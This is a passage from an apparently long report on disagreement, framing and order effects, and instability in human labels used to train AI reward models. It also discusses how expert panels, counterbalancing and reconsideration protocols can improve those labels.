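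In both of these tasks, every question had a correct answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied discussion in both an objective and a subjective classification task, which the University of Waterloo described as the first such study with crowdworkers. They also found that discussion can improve accuracy, and that talking through the reasons is an important part of the process.

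A follow-up paper, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), examined why some disagreements persist after discussion. It analysed 4,543 cases in which experts had discussed how to classify a stage of sleep. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines influenced both whether experts disagreed at first and whether discussion resolved the disagreement. A team can act on each of these causes separately. For example, it can rewrite an unclear guideline, but more discussion won't fix a poor recording.

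The most useful product of a discussion may be a new rule rather than a label, because a rule also applies to items that the panel never sees. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people discussed a disputed case and then wrote a guideline together for similar cases. Records of a discussion can also train other labellers. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with ten non-specialist eye-care professionals. Those who read the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who learned only which of their own labels were wrong.

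AI models don't yet seem able to simulate such a discussion reliably. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), AI agents received two human experts' original labels and debated the cases where the experts had disagreed. The agents reached the experts' actual consensus in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when each agent had a persona based on an expert's doctoral thesis.

### Physicians and professionals as graders

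For HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for good answers, such as referring an emergency to urgent care. They also judged whether a set of AI responses met 34 widely shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. In most cases two physicians had judged the same response against the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and a rough calculation gives a kappa of just under 0.4.

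Most of the variation in labels (81.8%) depended on the particular case, and differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4%, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause. Physicians didn't agree noticeably more within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded.

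Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If physicians disagreed on 20% of clear, complete cases, for example, they would disagree on 39% of cases with these problems. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because experts can agree that the evidence is unclear. Adding missing details may therefore help more than adding another physician, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

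HealthBench also uses an AI model, GPT-4.1, to apply the physicians' criteria. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' judgements about as well as physicians matched one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 responses and obtained almost exactly the original score. The grader is therefore a reasonable substitute for a single physician, but this agreement can't show which of two disagreeing physicians was right.

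Later medical benchmarks still rely on physicians to set their standards. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, each with its own criteria from physicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, physicians curated 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, and two AI judges apply them. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks that a panel of 11 physicians reviewed in several rounds. The physicians commented on each task, AI agents revised it, and the physicians then approved or rejected every change, giving a reason. In all three, the experts work mostly on the standards, which a team can reuse for every new model.

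In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead had professionals judge finished work, such as legal documents and engineering designs, from 44 occupations. The experts who created the tasks averaged 14 years of experience and had passed an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other experts in the same occupation then compared AI models' work with a human professional's, without labels to show which was which. The blinding was imperfect because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally named itself.

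A comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so 220 tasks would require about 2,000 hours per model if the graders made every comparison separately. Pairs of experts still agreed only 71% of the time, with half credit given when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would score about 56%. An AI grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

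GDPval's experts wrote detailed justifications but graded separately, so their reported agreement doesn't show how much disagreement a discussion would have resolved. Experts who disagreed may have noticed different errors, or they may have agreed on the errors but weighed accuracy against presentation differently.

### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such differences in two large collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers, and they disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs, leaving aside weak preferences. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer, and they disagreed in the same way on 24% of pairs. The researchers examined samples by hand and identified ten causes. The table shows the most common, with a plausible remedy for each.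 The percentages overlap because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% | A policy on length, if the supervisor wants one |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | A style guide |
| A request with several meanings | 20% | 22% | Finding out what the user meant |
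| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Checking and discussion |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Probably nothing |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% | A decision by the supervisor |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | A decision by the supervisor |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% | Information about the user |

Errors played a part in at most a quarter of these disagreements, so a panel looking for the correct answer would often find that there isn't one. The proportions would presumably differ for medical advice or computer code, where errors matter more than style. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) recommends examining the item, the labeller and the set of available labels together, because a problem with any one of them can make the others seem faulty. For instance, a careful labeller will seem unreliable if most of their items are ambiguous.

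### Conformity, status and polarisation

People may also change their labels just to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone else in the room gave the same obviously wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. They conformed much less often if even one other person dissented. A labeller who disagrees with two senior colleagues on a difficult medical question has more reason than Asch's participants to doubt their own judgement, so the pressure may be stronger.

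*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes the concern that vocal leaders and confirmation bias can distort a panel's consensus. If members write down their own labels before the discussion, they can't wait to hear what the leader thinks. Anonymous written exchanges hide rank, although an expert's style may still identify them. In a meeting, the chair can ask junior members to speak first and invite whoever holds the minority view to explain it fully. Members can then label again in private. If a panel that seemed unanimous splits again, some members had stopped arguing without being persuaded.

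Discussion can nevertheless improve a group's judgement considerably. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event. Participants first estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower on their own. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions, after which everyone answered again alone. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of the first answers from 1,400 individuals. Answering a second time without discussion reduced the error of averaged individual answers by less than 3%.

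In a smaller laboratory version, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. But they also gave fairly high ratings, between 6.0 and 6.9 out of 10, to the statement that they had followed whoever sounded most confident, which is a good strategy only when confident people are usually right.

After discussion, members of each group moved closer together, while the groups moved further apart. Psychologists use the term "polarisation" for the tendency of discussion to push groups towards more extreme positions. In this experiment, the spread between groups was useful because errors in different directions partly cancelled out. Averaging revised answers that each came from a different group, instead of several from the same group, reduced the error of the average by a further 26%.

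A team with twelve experts might therefore do better with four panels of three than with one panel of twelve, if the panels don't talk to each other. The gain could be smaller for labels, because the experiment used numerical estimates, which are easier to average than choices between two chatbot answers. Separate panels also let the team check its consensus. If two panels are each unanimous but give opposite labels, their unanimity is weak evidence that either label is right.

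### When to record a dissent

A panel should try to settle disagreements about checkable facts, such as whether ibuprofen interacts with apixaban. When the case lacks the information needed to decide, the team should add it or label the item as undecidable. Some apparent disagreements don't need to be resolved. In the myeloma study, for example, annotators sometimes gave correct answers at different levels of detail.

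Qualified experts may also disagree after seeing the same evidence. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists separately assessed 50 cancer cases, many of which the researchers had chosen because AI systems disagreed about them. The researchers kept the oncologists' disagreements as data instead of forcing a consensus, because they wanted to know where experts disagree. In a study of experts who classify sleep recordings, Schaekermann cites another reason to keep dissent: a dissenting position often comes with particular data or insights. Writing the dissent down preserves them for a later review.

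How to handle disagreement over taste or values depends on whose judgement the labels represent. If the labellers represent a community, in Coyne's terms, the split in their opinions is itself the result. If they stand in for a single supervisor, the panel should send the supervisor the strongest reasons on each side, because a majority of experts can't determine which risks the supervisor would accept.

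Forcing a consensus on such questions also changes what the model learns. Suppose 60% of experts prefer a cautious style of answer and 40% prefer a direct one. If the model starts out equally likely to use either style, training on the individual votes with the Bradley–Terry formula and β = 0.5 makes it choose the cautious style about 69% of the time. If discussion raises the cautious style's share of the recorded labels to 90%, the model chooses it about 99% of the time, even if the experts learned nothing new from the discussion.

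A team should store every expert's first and second labels and the reason for any change. But keeping the votes isn't enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models still strongly favoured one answer on items that divided people, even when trained on every individual vote. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at telling these items from those on which people agreed.

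## Wording and order of the questions

Labellers who know the same facts and share the same values can still give different labels, because the way a team asks a question affects the answer. Teams often use this on purpose, as in the ibuprofen case, where labellers judged safety under the careful protocol and helpfulness under the careless one. Different labels are to be expected there, but they are more of a problem when the question is the same in substance.

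A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording alone. Suppose a team asks half its labellers whether the company should allow Answer A, and the other half whether it should forbid Answer A. Anyone who wouldn't allow the answer ought to forbid it. In opinion surveys, though, more people refuse to allow something than agree to forbid it, so asking about allowing will probably produce more labels against the answer.

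An order effect is a change in judgement caused by the order of items or options. A labeller who has just rejected three dangerous medical answers may approve a slightly careless one that they would have rejected after seeing three excellent answers. Within a single comparison, an answer may gain votes just because it appears on the left.

### Why a label changes

Unstable labels can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, uses sixty years of survey research and psychology to distinguish these causes.

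Some labellers have no opinion on what they are asked to judge. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were close to random. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A labeller who must score the greeting "Hi there!" from 1 to 100 may likewise give a number without having an opinion.

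Other labellers form an opinion on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. They can find a chatbot's noncommittal reply to a political question balanced one day and evasive the next. Their labels still carry some information. If a labeller prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A, but it shouldn't learn a preference that depends on which answer was shown on the left.

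Labellers may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may answer firmly and consistently, so checking whether labellers give the same answers when asked again won't reveal the problem.

| Cause | Same question asked again | Same question in new words | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answer varies | Answer varies | Leave the label out |
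| Opinion formed on the spot | Answer may vary | Answer tends to follow the wording | Ask narrower questions, in several wordings |
| Different readings | Each person is consistent, but people disagree | The same, unless the new words settle the meaning | Define the term; ask labellers how they understood it |

In practice the first two rows are hard to separate, because a very unstable opinion produces the same pattern as no opinion.

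### One reply, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable labels in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to retest people, so the researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts with scores from the same person. A small language model rated the similarity of each pair, with 1 for identical prompts. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart.

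| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median labeller | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the labeller scored two different replies, and one may have been better. The median labeller's rate of 56.4% is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. It fits better with the 54.9% rate among a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix. PRISM participants often scored several models' replies to one message, so many of those pairs probably compare different replies too.

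PluriHarms has a similar problem. In 392 of the 673 comparisons, the researchers expected one request to score higher than the other. In 106 of these, labellers scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as expected, but the 35.7% inconsistency rate includes them.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the message, the reply and the model were all the same. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause:

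| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

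The researchers put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the "no opinion" group, but this is not an independent finding because content type was one of their five sorting criteria. They also matched only the message, reply and model, so someone who gives a greeting 10 points in one conversation and 100 in another might be reacting to the rest of the conversation.

The 44 cases can't provide a retest rate either, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores and did not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The cases show only that people sometimes score the same reply very differently.

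### One request, two wordings

All 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Labellers whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous manipulation of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
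| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One labeller gave 100 points to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to surface wording, since both requests seek the same dangerous information. But a labeller might take "maximize reactor power output" as a sign of an ordinary engineering goal and so interpret that request differently. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

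For the app requests, more than a fifth of labellers gave very different scores, but the averages in the table were almost the same, so the individual changes cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points, so the changes mostly went in one direction. Adding labellers would make the averages more precise in both cases, but it wouldn't remove the gap between the reactor requests.

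Without a retest on identical wording, it is also impossible to tell how much, if any, of the 24.2% or 22.2% is due to wording. Some labellers might have changed their scores by 30 points if they had seen the same request again. Ghafouri and colleagues tested new wordings in a survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, and only one pair showed a statistically significant shift.

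### Removing inconsistent labellers

The paper's most striking figure is that removing inconsistent labellers changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis used a different measure of consistency. Three language models assigned the PluriHarms requests to themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. They then calculated a ratio for each labeller and theme with at least five requests:

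inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's scores within the theme / variance expected for random sets of that labeller's scores

A ratio of 1 means that the labeller's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. When the researchers split the labellers at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each request and called the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They then compared verdicts from all labellers with those from each half.

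In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so these are 11.3% and 7.3%, or 18.6% together. The published figure therefore seems to combine both comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent half changes about one verdict in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

It is also unclear whether those changes are improvements. A theme can contain both mild and serious requests, so a careful labeller who scores them 20 and 90 will have a higher ratio than one who scores them all about 90. Removing the "inconsistent" labellers could therefore exclude some who just distinguished more finely between requests and keep some who were strict about everything, replacing one bias with another.

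Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call the effect of filtering on its performance an open question. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the ratio, so a team can't expect to use those traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

### A test with professional philosophers

A team might hope to get stable labels by hiring experts who have thought about the question for years. Philosophers have similarly debated whether their own expertise makes their moral judgements more stable. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* recounts that early studies of unstable moral judgements tested almost only people without philosophical training, so defenders of the profession could reply that the results did not apply to experts.

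*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested that reply with the trolley problem, a pair of moral dilemmas. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people judge Push to be worse, but those who consider Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly. Professional philosophers showed order effects of about the same size as two comparison groups did.

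The order also seemed to influence which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Labelling teams often ask experts to write general rules after discussing examples, and a different order of examples might lead to a different rule.

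A larger follow-up in 2015, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, replicated the effect on individual cases but not the effect on the doctrine (59% and 62%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants saw a case called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path, instead of Push.

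| Judgement | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch (1 = extremely good, 7 = extremely bad) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |

The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, and Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. On average, each saves 200. When the question described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose Programme B. When it described how many would die, 79% did. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

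Half the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, twice that of the other half. Reflection changed some judgements, since fewer people in this group rated the two trolley cases the same (39% compared with 54%). But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order or wording, for philosophers or anyone else.

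The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they had held stable opinions beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift was smaller among other philosophers (42% to 52%), but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A labeller's claim to have a settled view is therefore a poor reason to skip a retest.

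The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the effect of wording may be reasonable. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 will die" as "at least 600 will die", they have good reason to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect whenever people saw it. But choices moved closer to 50% when people had already answered a similar question with the opposite wording.

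These results are strong evidence against relying on expertise or a short pause to remove framing and order effects from moral judgements. They are weaker evidence about longer reflection, because the pause lasted only a minute and a half. They also don't transfer directly to questions with a factual answer. A pharmacist who looks up the interaction between ibuprofen and apixaban will find the same warning whichever answer they read first. But many labels about tone, politics or acceptable risk are more like trolley problems, which have no reference to consult.

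### Screen layout and neighbouring items

In ordinary labelling, even the layout of the questions can affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern and colleagues (2023) gave each labeller one of five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Some labellers, for example, answered both questions on one screen, while others answered them on separate screens. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive varied between versions, and so did the predictions of the models trained on each set of labels. The paper's title is their term for this influence of data-collection methods on labels and models. The models in the study classified tweets, so the size of the effect on a modern reward model is unknown.

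The items a labeller has just seen can also affect the next label. Beck and colleagues reported order effects in labels of hate speech and offensive language in 2024, and *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites similar findings for product reviews and emotional intensity. One of the Estonian project's labellers noticed, while scoring texts a second time, that after several highly subjective texts in a row they tended to give the next one a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, not an experimental result.

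The labeller's scores moved away from the preceding items, whereas judgements of Switch moved towards the judgement of Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that in moral dilemmas people change their judgement only of actions they would normally accept, and only straight after one they consider unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later results fit this only roughly, because Push also received a slightly milder rating when it came second (5.2 instead of 5.5). Since order can shift judgements in either direction, a team can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

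What labellers do before the first item can also affect their ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people in an elicitation condition, part of a project on using labellers' lived experience, with 44 in a control group. The average harm rating was 3.12 in the elicitation group and 2.78 in the control group. The elicitation group's ratings of each item also varied more. This group didn't spend more time on each item, so extra time can't explain the higher ratings. The change may suit a supervisor who wants labellers to draw on personal experience, but it may not suit one who wants them to apply a company policy.

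### How to reduce the effects

A team can build four countermeasures into the labelling software:

1. Shuffle the items separately for each labeller, so that no item always follows the same neighbour.
2. Show each answer first to half of the labellers, and store the order with the label.
3. Write several equivalent versions of the question, and assign them at random.
4. Offer a "no view" answer, separate from "equally good".

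Shuffling and swapping are forms of counterbalancing, which means arranging a task so that an unwanted influence acts equally in both directions. In an invented example, 100 labellers compare answers A and B. Of these, 50 prefer A, 30 prefer B, and 20 have no view and always choose whichever answer comes first. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry calculation from the start of the report, with β = 0.5 and a model that initially gives both answers equally often.

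| Protocol | Labels for A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 70% | 84% |
| B always first | 50% | 50% |
| Each answer first half the time | 60% | 69% |
| The same, with a "no view" answer | 62.5% | 74% |

Swapping the answers removes the advantage of coming first, but the 20 labels from people with no view remain in the data as noise. Half now favour A and half favour B, which makes the preference for A look weaker than it is among people who have a view.

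Randomising the order therefore averages the bias over many items but does not correct any single label. If a team collects one label per pair, each label in this example still has a one-in-five chance of depending only on position. That may be tolerable in a large training set, because the errors go in both directions, but it is a serious problem when one label decides whether a dangerous answer counts as acceptable.

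For important items, the team can show the same person both orders at different times and keep the preference only if it stays the same. Alternatively, it can divide the orders evenly among several people. With four labellers, it is better to assign two to each order than to toss a coin for each person, which gives an even split only 37.5% of the time.

Shuffling items can lower measured agreement between labellers. A fixed order can lead all labellers to make the same mistakes, and different orders turn some of those shared mistakes into disagreements. A lower kappa after shuffling may therefore reflect a bias that the old protocol had hidden, rather than less careful labelling.

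Equivalent wordings need more preparation, because a small edit can change the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as an invalid pair, since the second question adds a criterion. They accept "harmfulness" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is debatable because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. If labellers answer two versions differently, the team should first check whether they mean the same thing.

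Giving different labellers different versions of the questions requires no extra labels, but small effects are hard to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 390 independent labels per version. Combining results from many items makes that number easier to reach, but it can hide the effect of a wording that raises approval of some items and lowers it for others.

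Rewording the question also doesn't help when the frame is part of the item, as it was in the reactor requests. The item is part of the reward model's input, so the model can learn to treat one phrase as more alarming than another. To counter this, a team has to paraphrase the item itself and collect labels for each version. If the scores differ but the supervisor sees no relevant difference between the versions, the team can give them all the average score.

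To find out how stable the labels are, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Adding 500 repeats to a project of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, but that is too few to judge one person's consistency reliably. Someone whose true retest agreement is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. The results are more reliable when the team combines them across labellers or types of item.

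Of the four countermeasures, only the "no view" answer can remove an empty label instead of balancing it. It works best alongside two other choices, "equally good" and "I need more information", because a single "unsure" button would mix all three. A tie is a real judgement that a reward model can learn from, and a request for information means the team should supply a reference or find an expert.

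The option may also let people skip judgements they could have made. In 2002, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues published nine survey experiments in which offering a "no opinion" answer did not make the remaining answers more consistent over time. People who put in little effort were especially likely to choose it, so some of them may have had opinions they didn't bother to work out. Payment per item, which already rewards hurrying, would also reward skipping hard cases. But penalising the option would bring back the forced answers it is meant to prevent.

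A team can compare how often labellers choose "no view" on the same items. If one labeller chooses it far more often than the others, a short conversation may show whether they are skipping work or are unsure what the question means. If most labellers choose it for a particular item, the team should rewrite the question or ask the supervisor whether the item needs a label at all.

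## Asking labellers to reconsider their answers

When one person gives opposite labels to two nearly identical outputs, averaging the labels hides the conflict without settling it. The labeller may be able to settle it in a minute. In a conflict-and-revise protocol, the team finds labels that conflict with each other or with a principle the labeller accepts, then shows the labeller the conflict and asks what, if anything, should change.

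Asking labellers to reconsider their answers is probably the most direct way to get their reflective judgement. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) state the assumption behind this method, that revised answers are closer than first answers to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They concede that this may not hold, because getting somewhat closer to ideal conditions doesn't guarantee a better answer.

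### One conflict, step by step

In an invented example, one person asks a chatbot to word a message offering a brother a $2,000 loan, and another asks for the same kind of message to a cousin. The replies are almost identical, and both end by suggesting a signed note with repayment dates. A labeller marks the reply about the brother as acceptable on Monday, then marks the reply about the cousin as too preachy on Thursday.

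1. The labelling software searches for very similar outputs with opposite labels and finds this pair.
2. The labeller sees both requests, both replies and both labels, in random order.
3. The screen asks whether any difference between the two cases justifies different labels.
4. If the labeller answers no, they choose one label for both. If they answer yes, they describe the difference and both labels stand. They can also change both labels or say that they can't decide.

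The labeller might decide the note is sensible advice and change Thursday's label. Or they might point out that the second user had said she didn't mind if the money never came back, so the advice ignored her wishes. In that case the labels stay as they are, and the team has a possible new rule to propose to the supervisor.

Comparisons can conflict too, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Conflicting labels are probably common, since people in PRISM and PluriHarms often scored similar items differently. The only new information the labeller gets here is their own earlier answer, whereas panel members who relabel after a discussion have heard their colleagues' reasons.

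### Arguments for and against a rule

The research behind this method began with gambles. In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician. In a standard version, each option pays according to which of 100 lottery tickets comes up:

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
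| First choice: B | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice: D | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage's theory included the sure-thing principle, a rule that people should ignore outcomes the options share. Under this rule, anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Savage broke the rule himself when Allais questioned him. After thinking it over, he changed his answer, and he later wrote that he had "corrected an error".

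In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. Their 29 participants made choices of this kind, read an argument for the position they hadn't taken, and chose again. Breaking the rule remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues describe as puzzling, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, yet most followed the rule in the Allais problem.

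The first experiment was small and used imaginary money, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent experiments that support its result. In one, 147 people chose for real money. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading the argument in its favour, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading the argument against it. The arguments changed many individual answers but left the share of people who followed the rule almost the same.

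If a labelling team explains only why two labels should match, many labellers will probably make them match. The team still won't know whether those labellers would also have accepted an equally good argument for keeping the labels different.

### Showing people their own conflicts

In the 1970s, some experimenters asked people for the reasons behind their choices. Mongin (2017) calls this a forgotten avenue and recommends that decision theorists return to it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of studies using related methods since 2010 and distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers confront people directly, as Slovic and Tversky did. Others first ask people which rules they accept, then show them where their choices break those rules.

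Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, developed the approach that starts with rules. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they would let each of six rules determine a choice between gambles for them. One rule was transitivity, which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is no longer available. A labeller who ranks three outputs could break either rule. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule.

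The participants then made 33 choices designed to tempt them to break the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A labeller's sincere agreement with a guideline may therefore be weak evidence that their labels will follow it.

Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

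Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, without mentioning any rules. They presented the same underlying choice in several ways, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same odds. Whenever a student's answers differed, the student saw both and said whether the two situations called for different choices. Each session had two rounds of this. After each round, students whose choices had formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, could rank those options. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students invited back repeated the whole procedure.

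The returning students resolved 46.0% of the conflicts they saw. The share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When students left a conflict in place, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different and 25% of the time that they liked some of the options equally.

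One type of conflict did not become rarer. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had already given up a safe investment to reach that point, and the rate of this conflict was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. A conflict that remains after repeated review may reflect something the labeller cares about, even if the supervisor's guidelines treat that as irrelevant.

When students did revise, they said in 46% of cases that their first answer had been a mistake. In another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, so the procedure may have helped to create a judgement rather than uncover an existing one.

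### Pressure to please

People may also revise because they think the researcher wants them to. Benjamin and colleagues tested for this by mixing in pairs of choices that were already consistent and asking the same question about them. The returning students changed only 1.9% of these pairs, so being asked was not enough to make them change their answers.

That control does not rule out pressure to be consistent, though. Students were told on screen whether they had chosen the same option in both questions of a pair or different options. A student who felt pressure to be consistent would revise the conflicting pairs and leave the consistent ones alone, which is what the students did.

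Nielsen and Rehbeck used a control to check whether people were simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. Along with each sensible rule, they offered its opposite, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% accepted these opposite rules. When the choices of those who did conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. If people had simply been obeying, the results for sensible and opposite rules would have been similar.

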